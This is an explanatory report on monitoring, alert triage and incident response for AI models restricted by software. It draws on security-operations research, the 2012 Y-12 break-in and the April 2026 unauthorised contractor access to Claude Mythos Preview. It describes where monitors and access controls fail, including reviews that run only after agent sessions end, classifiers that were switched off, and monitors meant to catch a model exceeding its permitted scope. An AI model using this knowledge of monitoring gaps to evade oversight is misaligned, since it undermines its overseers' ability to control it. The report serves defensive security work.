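# Alert Escalation and Response for AI Systems Restricted by Software

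## How an alert becomes a response

Alert escalation is the practice of passing a warning from a monitoring system to people with the knowledge and authority to act on it. Hospitals, power plants and computer security teams all use some form of it. It is especially important for the most capable AI systems because their owners restrict them with software. The owner of a dangerous object can keep it in physical custody, which means holding it in a guarded place. An AI model may also run in a guarded building, but people and programs use it over a network, where the guards can't see them. The owner instead relies on software restrictions, which are limits on use enforced by accounts, keys, network rules or code. One example is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a model's actions can reach. Once an intruder or a model gets past such a limit, safety depends on whether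 monitoring detects the event and someone stops the activity before it does harm.

### From the event to the shutdown

An alert starts with a sensor, which here is usually a program that records events as they happen, such as logins, opened files, connections to outside addresses, and commands issued by a model. For a device far from its owner, the record may be an attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from the device about what hardware and software it is running. Nobody reads most of these records. Instead, a detection rule, or increasingly a language model, compares them with known signs of trouble and, when it finds a match, produces an alert, a message that something may be wrong. OpenAI has used its own GPT-5.4 Thinking model in this role. According to IT Brief UK, the model reviews each session of the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of its completion and assigns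 a category and a severity level. Because the review starts only after a session ends, it cannot stop anything an agent does during that session.

The next step is triage, the first check of whether an alert is real and how urgent it is. In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's networks, junior analysts (tier 1) do this work. They close most alerts and pass the rest to senior colleagues. They also set each alert's severity, the urgency level that determines who is told about it and how fast. Detection rules often come with a preset severity, and a busy team may simply use that. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested how well severity separates true alerts from false ones. They took eight datasets of alerts, from one company network and four test networks, and scored different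 ways of ranking the alerts. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so random ranking scores 0.5. Ranking by severity alone scored 0.72 on average, but results varied widely between datasets. Combining severity with the number, variety, rarity and irregularity of alerts on the same machine or user raised the score to 0.92.

Severity labels are even harder to set in advance for AI systems. Microsoft's guidance document *Incident response readiness for AI systems* uses the example of a model that gives wrong medical advice. This is far more serious than a wrong answer to a trivia question, though the fault in the model may be the same.

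An alert's severity determines where it goes. A minor alert joins a queue that someone works through in office hours. A serious alert becomes a page, which interrupts a named person at any hour and requires acknowledgement. That person is the on-call responder, who answers pages during a given period. Escalation means passing the alert to people with more knowledge or authority, or to the next person if the first does not answer. Someone must then decide what to do, and the same person or another carries out containment, which is action that stops an incident from spreading, such as ending a run, revoking credentials or isolating machines. Revoking credentials means withdrawing access the organisation had granted, by cancelling an account, a key or a permission. Microsoft advises its customers to contain an incident without waiting for the investigation, which makes particular sense for a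 language model because the cause of its behaviour may never be traced to a single defect.

### The time condition

All of this helps only if it is quick enough. The condition is

*detection time + triage time + decision time + shutdown time < time to harm*

where the time to harm runs from the start of the dangerous activity to the moment when the damage is done. Waiting counts. The hours that an alert spends in a queue belong to triage time, and the minutes that a page spends unanswered belong to decision time.

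The security writer Winn Schwartau expresses an idea that predates these AI systems as P > D + R, meaning that a protection must hold for longer than detection and reaction take together. Schwartau divides reaction into notifying someone, getting that person to where they can act, and fixing the problem, and allows two, five and two minutes for them. Schwartau admits that the five minutes is optimistic. Notification alone can take as long as 64 hours if it has to wait from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. Since nobody can say how long a firewall will hold, Schwartau sets P to zero for computer networks and treats the whole of D + R as exposure. That is prudent, but somewhat too pessimistic as a description, because even an intruder who meets no obstacle needs time to find and copy what is valuable. Responders have to act before the intruder finishes.

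Suppose an intruder has taken over an account at an AI company and needs 60 minutes (an invented figure) to copy confidential files to an outside server.

| Stage (invented figures, in minutes) | Weekday afternoon | Saturday, 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 5 |
| Triage, with time in the queue | 15 | 25 |
| Decision, with time to reach someone | 12 | 40 |
| Shutdown | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 73 |

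On the weekday, the company cuts off access with 25 minutes to spare. On Saturday, the first on-call responder sleeps through the page for 15 minutes. The second answers but has no authority to cut off the account, and spends 25 minutes finding a manager who does. The intruder finishes copying the files 13 minutes before losing access. A faster shutdown would help little, since that stage takes only three minutes. If the second responder had standing permission to revoke the key and took two minutes to decide, the total would fall to 50 minutes and the intruder would get only some of the files. Schwartau recommends such an arrangement, in which management agrees in advance how to react to a given condition, and the administrator reacts first and telephones afterwards.

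Microsoft advises organisations to be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't count the time before the declaration. In the Saturday example, nobody could declare an incident until triage finished, half an hour in, so the company could meet the target and still lose everything.

The time real intruders need varies widely. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 596 alerts from the SOC of a large internet company and found that most of the attacks behind them ended within four hours, though a few lasted more than a day and the longest up to a month.

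### Why most alerts are false

Because serious events are rare, even a good monitor can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 sessions a day, 10 of them serious, and its monitor catches 90% of the serious sessions and flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, triage needs about 168 staff hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the week. The workload could be higher, since Li and colleagues report that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for a single high-severity alert.

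In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are serious, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags, then the chance that a given alert is real is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on *f*. In the example, a perfect catch rate would raise that share only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about nine in every million harmless sessions, less than a hundredth of the example's 0.1% rate.

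Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, calling it the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits it and argues that the field still has no clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate would be. Part of the trouble is that the term has two meanings. Axelsson uses it for the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, which is 0.1% in the example. Other researchers use it for the share of alarms that turn out to be false, which is 99.1% in the same example. A vendor can therefore truthfully quote a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to a customer who will find that 99.1% of the alarms are false.

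### What overload does to a security team

The best measurement of the problem comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, which has thousands of servers and a SOC of nine people. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115 million of the centre's network alerts from 2018 to 2022, together with the SOC's own reports on successful attacks. The centre received an average of 134,000 alerts a day in the first part of the period and about 25,000 a day in the second, after it had improved its rules and begun to block some traffic automatically. In the second part, 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks and 27% from failed attempts. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. The researchers could not classify the rest. Automatic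 blocking handled 45% of the alerts, leaving nearly 14,000 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 2,300 staff hours a day, so nine people can have examined only a small fraction of them individually.

These figures come from one centre with an unusually open network, and they count raw alerts from a single monitoring tool. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives lower figures, with the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, though it notes that some reports run well above ten thousand. Uetz and colleagues recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from just six rules of one tool at a real company. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what people count and at which point in the filtering they count it. By the figures in *From Hype to ROI*, the 1,009 daily alerts in the invented example would put the AI company among the busiest SOCs.

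Alarm fatigue, or alert fatigue, occurs when people face so many false alerts that they begin to miss the real ones. The experimental evidence for it is mixed, though almost everyone in the field takes it for granted. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), volunteers at a university, many of them students, judged simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The second group took 40% longer, and only a third of the alarms that its median member escalated were real, compared with 80% in the first group. But it caught just as many of the true alarms. Its members coped by escalating more, which shifts work to whoever reviews the escalated alarms.

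The experiment lasted under an hour, so it cannot show how months of false alarms affect a person. Its false-alarm rates were also well below those that SOCs face. Layman and Roden cite an earlier study of phishing emails in which detection suffered only when 99% of the messages were harmless, which is close to the rate in the example above. They also review older laboratory work in which operators who were told that an alarm was right a quarter of the time responded to it about a quarter of the time. The loss of time is well established and follows from simple arithmetic. It is plausible that very high false-alarm rates also dull attention, but the direct evidence from security work is still thin.

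### Four ways the chain fails

An incident can go unanswered in four different ways, and fixing one may not help with the others, or may make them worse.

Some attacks raise no alert. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the alert data, four could not be detected by the network alerts. Microsoft warns that ordinary security monitoring misses much of what goes wrong with AI systems, such as a sudden change in the pattern of a model's outputs. False alarms also contribute to missed alerts, because people usually fix a rule that raises too many of them by adding an exception. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exceptions were still in force three years later. This pattern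 held whether or not the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a given kind of attack. Each exception was probably reasonable when it was added, but nobody was responsible for removing it later.

In other cases nobody sees the alert in time. At the NCSA one night in November 2021, an intruder got into a badly configured database server at 03:42. The first alert came two minutes later, but an analyst did not recognise the attack and cut the server off until 07:11, nearly three and a half hours after that. By then the incident had set off 1,101 alerts, on a network where the average machine produced 0.14 in a four-hour window. More attacks at the centre began outside working hours than within them, and discoveries peaked between eight and ten in the morning. One good measure of this failure is the uninvestigated rate from *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue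 Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), which is the share of alerts on which nobody has made any decision. If the invented AI company had three analysts on duty around the clock instead of the seven it needs, they would get through 432 of the 1,009 daily alerts, and on an average day five of the nine serious ones would still be waiting at midnight.

Someone may also read an alert and wrongly judge it harmless. This failure is the hardest to notice, since a closed alert often gets no second look. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) observed five junior analysts at a commercial SOC during 400 alert investigations. Some of the alerts came from attacks that the researchers had replayed into the system. In about half of the investigations, the analysts did not look at related alerts, and in nearly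 half they did not check whether the alert was relevant to the customer. Often they relied on remembering that an alert went off frequently. The analysts had only about three months' experience each, but beginners do much of the triage in this industry.

Giving the task to a language model does not by itself solve the problem. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built in five common ways on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. Every design missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%. The agents tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless, when it showed only that one search had found nothing. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In a sixth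 design, one agent must commit to a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third demands stronger evidence for dismissal than for escalation. This design missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 1% of the harmless ones. If those rates carried over to the invented service, its staff would see about 20 alerts a day instead of 1,009. That is far from certain, because nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from the noisy scanning of a web server, and only five came from anything else.

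Finally, the alert may reach a person who cannot act on it. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives an example from outside computing. Early on 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the plane and was heading for Geneva. Detection took no effort, but the Swiss Air Force did not operate before eight on weekdays, and the plane landed at 6:02 without an escort. In a company, responders more often lack permission than equipment. Schwartau describes firms that nearly halted during an attack because they had no procedure for responding, and Microsoft's first rule for AI incidents is that someone must clearly be in command. A more radical remedy is the pause by default, a rule that activity stops unless responders clear the alert within a set time. The activity then stops even if the person who receives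 the alert is absent or powerless to act.

### When software is the only barrier

Fences and walls at a guarded site delay intruders, who have to be there in person, as three people were at the Y-12 nuclear site in 2012. Software restrictions cause much less delay once someone is past them. The intruder at the NCSA used the captured server to probe 250 outside machines within five seconds. Microsoft observes that an AI system with a gap in its safety filter can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer has seen the first. Copying a file is also harder to notice than stealing an object, because the original file stays in place.

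The same conditions also help the defender, because nobody has to travel to the scene. An administrator can revoke a key or end a run from anywhere in seconds, and a program can do it automatically. On that November night, the NCSA's automatic system blocked the intruder's scans of the centre's own network, but the attacks on outside machines continued until the analyst stepped in at 07:11. Where software is the only barrier, people usually take longer to triage an alert and decide what to do than to carry out the shutdown. Unlike physical recovery, revoking access cannot bring back a copy that has already left.

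If the system cut access on every alert, it would interrupt about 111 harmless sessions for each serious one, using the invented numbers above. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much harm an interruption does and how quickly someone can undo it. A user who has to log in again loses a minute, but interrupting a training run or a hospital's system may do much more harm. The NCSA let its system block only high-confidence patterns, and even so, about two in five of the alerts it blocked had a harmless explanation, according to figures from Yang and colleagues.

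## A guarded nuclear site: the Y-12 break-in of 2012

Nuclear security engineers work with the same time condition, but they can lengthen the time to harm by putting walls in an intruder's way. In July 2012, three peace activists broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the US Department of Energy (DOE) processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. Alarms went off and guards misjudged them, but the activists got no further than the outside of the building that holds the uranium.

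### Detection, delay and response

In its *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives a protection system three main functions: detection, delay and response. Detection begins when a sensor reacts and ends when someone has established the cause, so it includes what computer security teams call triage. Delay slows the intruder down, usually with barriers. Response means getting enough guards to the right place to stop the intruder. Delay helps the guards only if it comes after the first detection. A strong outer wall without a sensor gives them no extra time, because they don't yet know that anyone is there.

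An alarm is therefore useful only if the guards can respond before the intruder finishes. US nuclear regulations, published in the eCFR, require barriers that delay intruders long enough for responders to keep them out. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, defines the critical detection point as the last detection point on an intruder's path that still leaves the guards enough time to respond.

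The example below uses a site with a fence, a building door and a hardened inner door, each with a sensor that sounds an alarm when the intruder gets through. The barrier times are the longest sample times in *UFC 4-021-02NF* (Unified Facilities Criteria, 2006), a US military design guide. Most of the other figures are invented.

| Intruder's task | Time taken | Time left when the sensor sounds |
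|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Cross 600 feet of open ground | 1 minute | (no sensor) |
| Break through the building door | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Break through the inner door | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Take the material | 3 minutes | (no sensor) |

The guards need one minute to assess an alarm and five to arrive. The building door is the critical detection point, since an alarm there leaves them a minute to spare, while an alarm at the inner door brings them three minutes too late. If the fence sensor catches 80% of intruders, the building door sensor catches 70%, and the two fail independently, the chance that the guards arrive in time is

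1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.94

The inner door's sensor doesn't count in the calculation, however good it is, because it reacts only when the door opens. It would count if it reacted to the first blow on the door, when seven minutes are left. The IAEA then multiplies the result by the chance that the guards defeat the intruder once they arrive. If that chance is 90%, the whole system works about 85% of the time.

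Now suppose a camera breaks and a guard has to go and check the cause of each alarm, which adds two minutes. The response time rises to eight minutes, the critical detection point moves back to the fence, and the chance of arriving in time falls from 94% to 80%, even though the barriers and sensors haven't changed.

### The night of 28 July

Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Gregory Friedman, the Department of Energy's Inspector General, told a U.S. House committee that the site was the department's Fort Knox. At about 4:30 on a Saturday morning, three activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through four fences and reached the uranium store. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and beat on the wall with a hammer. The outermost fence had no sensors, so the time the activists spent getting past it gave the guards no extra time to respond.

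The three inner fences did have sensors. According to the Times Free Press, documents from the site's operating contractor show that the activists set off three different types of alarm, which together "suggested a pathway was being followed". The rules required a patrol to go to the spot. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the fullest public account of the response, reports that the guard force knew of the alarms immediately, but nobody promptly sent an officer.

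Assessment failed in several ways. A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been out of service for about six months. An officer inside the building used a movable camera, against policy, and missed the trespassers although they were in the picture. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the window. Guards who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work, which they said often happened in the dark without notice. Another device had a feature that would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but the feature was not working. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because the tests checked only that the device was sending a signal.

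When an officer arrived, he stayed in his vehicle, took a call from a supervisor, and noticed the three only when they walked up and surrendered. He did not draw his weapon or stop them from taking things out of their backpacks. A supervisor eventually took control. The officer, who lost his job, later told Oak Ridge Today that he had been alone for three to five minutes with unarmed people who obeyed his instructions, and had felt no threat. The three did not turn out to be a threat, but he could not have known what was in their backpacks.

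The DOE Office of Inspector General published no clock times, so outsiders cannot calculate how late the guards were. By the time the guards first saw the activists, the last fence had failed and only the building still protected the uranium. Representative Michael Turner said at the hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013) that a real attack would have ended in catastrophe. Other officials had more faith in the building, and one defended an earlier decision to leave out an extra barrier around it by saying the building was secure enough. The break-in could not settle that question, because the activists had bolt cutters and a hammer. But the walls kept standing while the guards made their mistakes, and the main thing physical custody adds to an alarm is a barrier that delays an intruder even when nobody is paying attention.

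### False alarms and broken cameras

The guards had grown used to false alarms. ExchangeMonitor mentions reports of as many as 200 a day, or about one every seven minutes. Part of the cause was Argus, a new alarm system that the site had connected to its old sensors and wiring to save money. Argus was more sensitive than its predecessor. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) puts the resulting rise in false and nuisance alarms at nearly 25%. Staff had listed almost 200 problems with Argus before the changeover, 36 of them critical, but the project manager put off fixing them until the system was running.

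A senior official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons sites, thought false alarms might have made the guards complacent. Silencing an alarm without looking is what one would expect from alarm fatigue, but one night cannot prove that false alarms were the cause.

The cameras stayed broken because the guards who needed them worked for one contractor, WSI, while another, B&W Y-12, maintained them. DOE required work on "critical" equipment to begin within 24 hours, but Y-12 rated cameras one level lower, as "security significant", so repairs could wait. Until a camera was repaired, the site relied on a substitute, such as sending a guard to look, which causes the two-minute delay in the example above. WSI had also cut patrols to save money. Guards often learned that a camera was broken only when they tried to use it.

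Federal officials received a daily list of faulty equipment, but they told the DOE Office of Inspector General that they could not make the contractor repair anything as long as a substitute was in place. At a 2013 hearing, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee described this policy as "eyes on, hands off". Under this policy, B&W Y-12 was rated "excellent" for security in the year before the break-in and earned $51 million in incentive fees, as Representative Loretta Sanchez pointed out to the House Armed Services Committee. The two cameras that mattered that night were easy to repair. According to AIP, one only needed switching on and the other took 24 hours to fix.

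### What changed, and whether it worked

Within a day, Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical. It stopped nuclear work until staff had been retrained, and began adding barriers around the uranium store. In *Statement of Hon. Daniel B. Poneman* (2013), DOE's then deputy secretary lists the larger changes the department had made by the following March. It had ended WSI's contract, replaced senior managers, begun unannounced inspections, and put the guards and their equipment under one contractor.

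Oak Ridge Today reported the following May that Y-12 said it had repaired all the fence sensors and cleared the backlog of critical repairs. Y-12 also said that it had set a 24-hour limit for such repairs and greatly reduced false alarms, and that its guards had successfully defended against two mock attacks. These claims came from the site itself, which had also reported favourably on its security before the break-in.

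Inspectors gave guards a knowledge test after the break-in, and the DOE Office of Inspector General found that the guards had received the test and its answers in advance. The contractor's staff denied any intention to cheat, but the office doubted them. In its 2015 audit, the office calculated that false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35% of the alarms that operators handled in an average month between May 2012 and July 2014. That average includes the weeks before the break-in and shows no trend, so it is compatible with the improvement that Y-12 reported. It is also low by the standards of computer security, although the remaining alarms presumably came from authorised work and not from intruders. Even so, operators told the auditors that the false and nuisance alarms kept distracting them. A site review estimated that a full repair would cost about $300 million.

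At headquarters, NNSA started an inspection programme, then dropped it, and reorganised its security office twice. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that NNSA had done this without the overall plan its own task force had recommended. The repairs at Y-12 seem to have been real, but the old sensors kept producing false alarms for at least two more years.

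### Software measures that buy time

A company that hosts an AI model has few barriers that delay an intruder as a wall does, because most software restrictions either hold completely or fail all at once. Engineers can measure how long a person with tools needs to get through a steel door, but they can't do the same for an intruder and a sandbox. Logs, anomaly detectors and attestation can detect an intruder but don't cause any delay.

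A bandwidth cap, which limits how fast data can leave a network, does create delay, and the owner can calculate how much. If a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, fill one terabyte, they could leave over a connection of ten gigabits a second in about 13 minutes. With a cap of ten megabytes a second, the transfer would take nearly 28 hours. The slow responders in the earlier Saturday example needed 68 minutes from the alert to the shutdown. Without the cap, their critical detection point comes well before the transfer starts, so an alert about outgoing traffic would come too late. With the cap, they could stop the transfer even if the alert came when 95% of the file had gone, and an incomplete set of weights is probably of little use to a thief. The cap protects small files much less, because a one-megabyte document would leave in a tenth of a second, and losing even half of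 a collection of secret documents is serious.

Rate limits restrict how many requests an account can make in a given time. With a limit of 500 an hour, an intruder who needs 10,000 answers from a model would take 20 hours with one account, or one hour with 20 accounts. If a single answer is enough to do harm, the limit provides no delay.

Staged approvals come closest to a guarded door. A second person is alerted to a large export or a change of permissions before it happens, and must agree before it can go ahead. This has the weakness that Y-12 exposed, because someone who sees dozens of harmless requests a day may start to approve them without looking. A fixed waiting period, such as 24 hours before a new export permission takes effect, avoids this because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but honest staff have to wait as well.

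The comparison with Y-12 fails when the danger is theft. A uranium thief has to carry the material out, which gives the guards more time, and a later stocktake will show that it is missing. Police may still recover it. Copying data leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing and there is nothing to recover. The activists at Y-12 also had only one attempt before their arrest, whereas a remote intruder can fail many times without meeting a guard.

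It holds up better when the danger is misuse of a model that stays on its owner's machines. The owner can stop the misuse by revoking the user's account, although it can't take back answers the model has already given. The maker of a chip in a buyer's building can't cut off access this way.

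## A restricted model reached through a contractor: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic judged its AI model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Approved users send it requests over a network and never hold a copy. In April 2026 a small group of outsiders used the model, and Anthropic took about two weeks to stop them, apparently because nobody at the company knew about them.

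### Who was allowed to use it

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use it to find and repair software weaknesses. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in the major operating systems and browsers. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) counts 12 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and mentions about 40 further organisations.

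The list has only about 50 organisations, but each has many employees, who use the model through accounts and keys. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people probably had access and that a leak was almost inevitable.

Anthropic also depends on data-labelling vendors, outside companies whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers to produce training data. These workers use platforms separate from the service that customers use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and the vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. Most of them were presumably never meant to use Mythos Preview.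 The separation protects customers' data and Anthropic's core network, but it also creates a second set of accounts and logs, and it may not be clear which company is monitoring them.

### Two weeks of use

Outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later, on 21 April. It described a handful of people in a private online forum who had used the model regularly since the announcement. They gave Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, and they still had access when the article was published. Someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped them.

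Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

Anthropic gave more details on 14 August in a long report on the risks of its models. According to The Next Web's summary, Anthropic received an outside tip in April and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used models outside their assigned work. The contractors had this access for several weeks, and could reach Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, adds that the contractors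 did not get in through the service that customers use.

This is probably the incident that Bloomberg described, though neither summary mentions the forum. The month, model and setting match, and the two weeks fit the time between Anthropic's announcement and Bloomberg's article. However, Bloomberg described a group of forum users helped by a contractor, and Anthropic's report describes several contractors.

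No internal alert is known to have fired. The published accounts mention only the tip and don't identify who sent it. The tip may have come from Bloomberg's reporters asking for comment, or from someone who knew the group.

Detection therefore took about 14 days, more than 99% of the time the outsiders had access, and containment took 90 minutes. If Anthropic had responded twice as fast, it would have shortened their access by only 45 minutes. It is unclear whether the 90 minutes include the time the company spent checking the tip.

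Serious harm could have come much sooner. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model in the evening to find serious software flaws and had working attacks the next morning. At that pace, the outsiders had about 14 chances to do the same. They reportedly acted out of curiosity, and The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users* (2026), which carries Reuters' summary of the story, says they did not use the model for cybersecurity. The restrictions had already failed, and the group's own choice prevented harm.

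### Why nothing looked wrong

When someone logs in with a stolen or borrowed credential, the system checks that the account exists and has permission, then records an ordinary login. After that, monitoring can detect the misuse only through unusual activity, and this group did very little that was unusual. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Such requests contain nothing dangerous for a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests for dangerous content, to flag.

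Harmful use gives defenders more evidence, though a single request may still look innocent. Anthropic's (2026) report on attacks it had disrupted includes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys against several victims. According to rud.is, Anthropic has seen intruders use a customer's account or key to attack that same customer, and it caught several of them only by examining many requests over time.

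Several slightly unusual requests from one account can together be strong evidence of misuse, even when each is weak evidence alone. Suppose that intruders control five of the 50,000 contractor accounts, or one in 10,000, and that an intruder is 1.5 times as likely as an honest worker to send a given unusual request. One such request raises the odds of misuse only to 1.5 in 10,000, which nobody would investigate. Thirty multiply the odds by 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000, and bring the probability of misuse to 95%. The real gain would be smaller, because the calculation treats the requests as independent, and an honest worker with an unusual assignment would also send thirty unusual requests.

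To make such comparisons, a company has to keep its records and read enough of them. Anthropic now requires customers of some of its most capable models to let it keep their data for 30 days, which is unwelcome to those who had chosen a service that stores nothing. Reading the records is also expensive. According to rud.is, when Anthropic monitors its own internal traffic, it samples some categories at 0.2% and the rest at 0.02%. At those rates, someone who sends 200 requests has a 33% or 4% chance of having at least one read. The contractors' platforms may have had different rates, but any sampling scheme has trouble catching a small group that uses a model lightly.

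The choice of model would have been a better signal in this case. The contractors used models outside their assigned work, so a rule could compare each request with the list of models assigned to that account. If a rule about unusual working hours flagged 1% of honest accounts each week, it would raise about 500 false alerts and at most five true ones. If a rule about unassigned models flagged one honest account in 10,000, because a manager forgot to update the list, it would raise about five false alerts for the same five true ones. The system could also refuse such requests and raise an alert for each refusal. Both measures depend on someone keeping the list up to date for tens of thousands of temporary workers.

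Anthropic discovered a worse gap on the same platforms that April. For eleven months, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging of what they flagged, so there was nothing to review. Mythos Preview ran without this blocking during the two weeks of unauthorised access. If the group had asked about pathogens, the request would probably have gone through without an alert.

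Anthropic later had another model search the old conversations, about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and that all but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse. This is reassuring about the past, but a search months later can't prevent misuse that has already happened. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist. Its previous risk report, in February, had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

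### Alerts in a supplier's systems

The Next Web blamed the April incident on the gap between Anthropic's controls over its own systems and a vendor's controls over the vendor's systems. Monitoring has the same gap. A vendor knows which of its workers are on shift, which have left the firm and which machines they normally use. The AI company knows what prompts each account sent and which model answered. Neither has all of this information, and only the AI company can revoke access to the model.

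An alert should page the on-call responders at both the supplier and the AI company at once. The supplier's staff can question the worker but may be unable to stop the worker's key from working elsewhere, and the AI company's responder can't tell on their own whether the worker had a good reason. The AI company's responder should be able to suspend the key before the supplier has finished checking, since wrongly suspending a labelling account loses little more than some hours of work, which the company can pay for.

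Suppliers may not like this arrangement. A supplier that reports a breach could lose the contract, so it has a reason to investigate quietly first. Automatic forwarding removes that choice, but it also sends the supplier's false alarms to a second team. A supplier that works for several AI companies also can't show one company records about another's projects. Suppliers could reasonably forward only alerts about restricted models and about keys used from an unfamiliar place, and handle the rest themselves.

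It is unclear how far Anthropic has settled these questions. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) observes that the group's methods were ordinary and well known, and advises companies to examine their AI vendors more closely. In July, Anthropic disclosed another supplier-side problem, in which an evaluation partner's misconfigured environment had given Anthropic's models internet access. That September, US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to ask the company whether anyone had collected the environment's network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered an earlier question about when its staff must escalate incidents to the leadership.

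By then, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had set out new practices for outside evaluators, who must run a monitor that alerts a human and ends the run if a model goes beyond its permitted scope. The published version does not specify whether that human works for the evaluator or for Anthropic. Anthropic was still preparing similar practices for partners that use Mythos 5, a later model. The monitor is designed to catch a model that misbehaves, so it would not have caught the April group, whose members got ordinary answers from a model that was working normally.

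### Choosing a response

An owner that hosts its model has several ways to intervene. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early catalogue of them published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorts them into restrictions on users, limits on frequency, restrictions on capabilities, restrictions on uses, and shutdown. It borrows the surrounding procedure from computer security and suggests that a SOC could run it. The table covers the options most relevant to the April case, including the removal of a whole supplier, which the catalogue would class as blocking a group of users.

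| Response | What the company must know first | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one account or key | Which account is involved | Its user, and anyone who shares the key |
| Limit the rate of requests | That the harm depends on volume | Heavy users |
| Remove a capability | Which kind of request is dangerous | Everyone who needs that capability |
| Cut off a supplier | Which supplier the activity comes through | All of the supplier's workers on the project |
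| Withdraw the model | Only that the model is involved | Every user |

A company needs to know less before using a broader response. This matters most in the first hour of an incident, when responders may know that a supplier's environment is involved but not which of its accounts. They can cut off the whole supplier, find the account, and then restore access for everyone else. Cutting off a data-labelling vendor does little harm, because its work can wait a day. A rate limit would have done little to stop a few people building websites.

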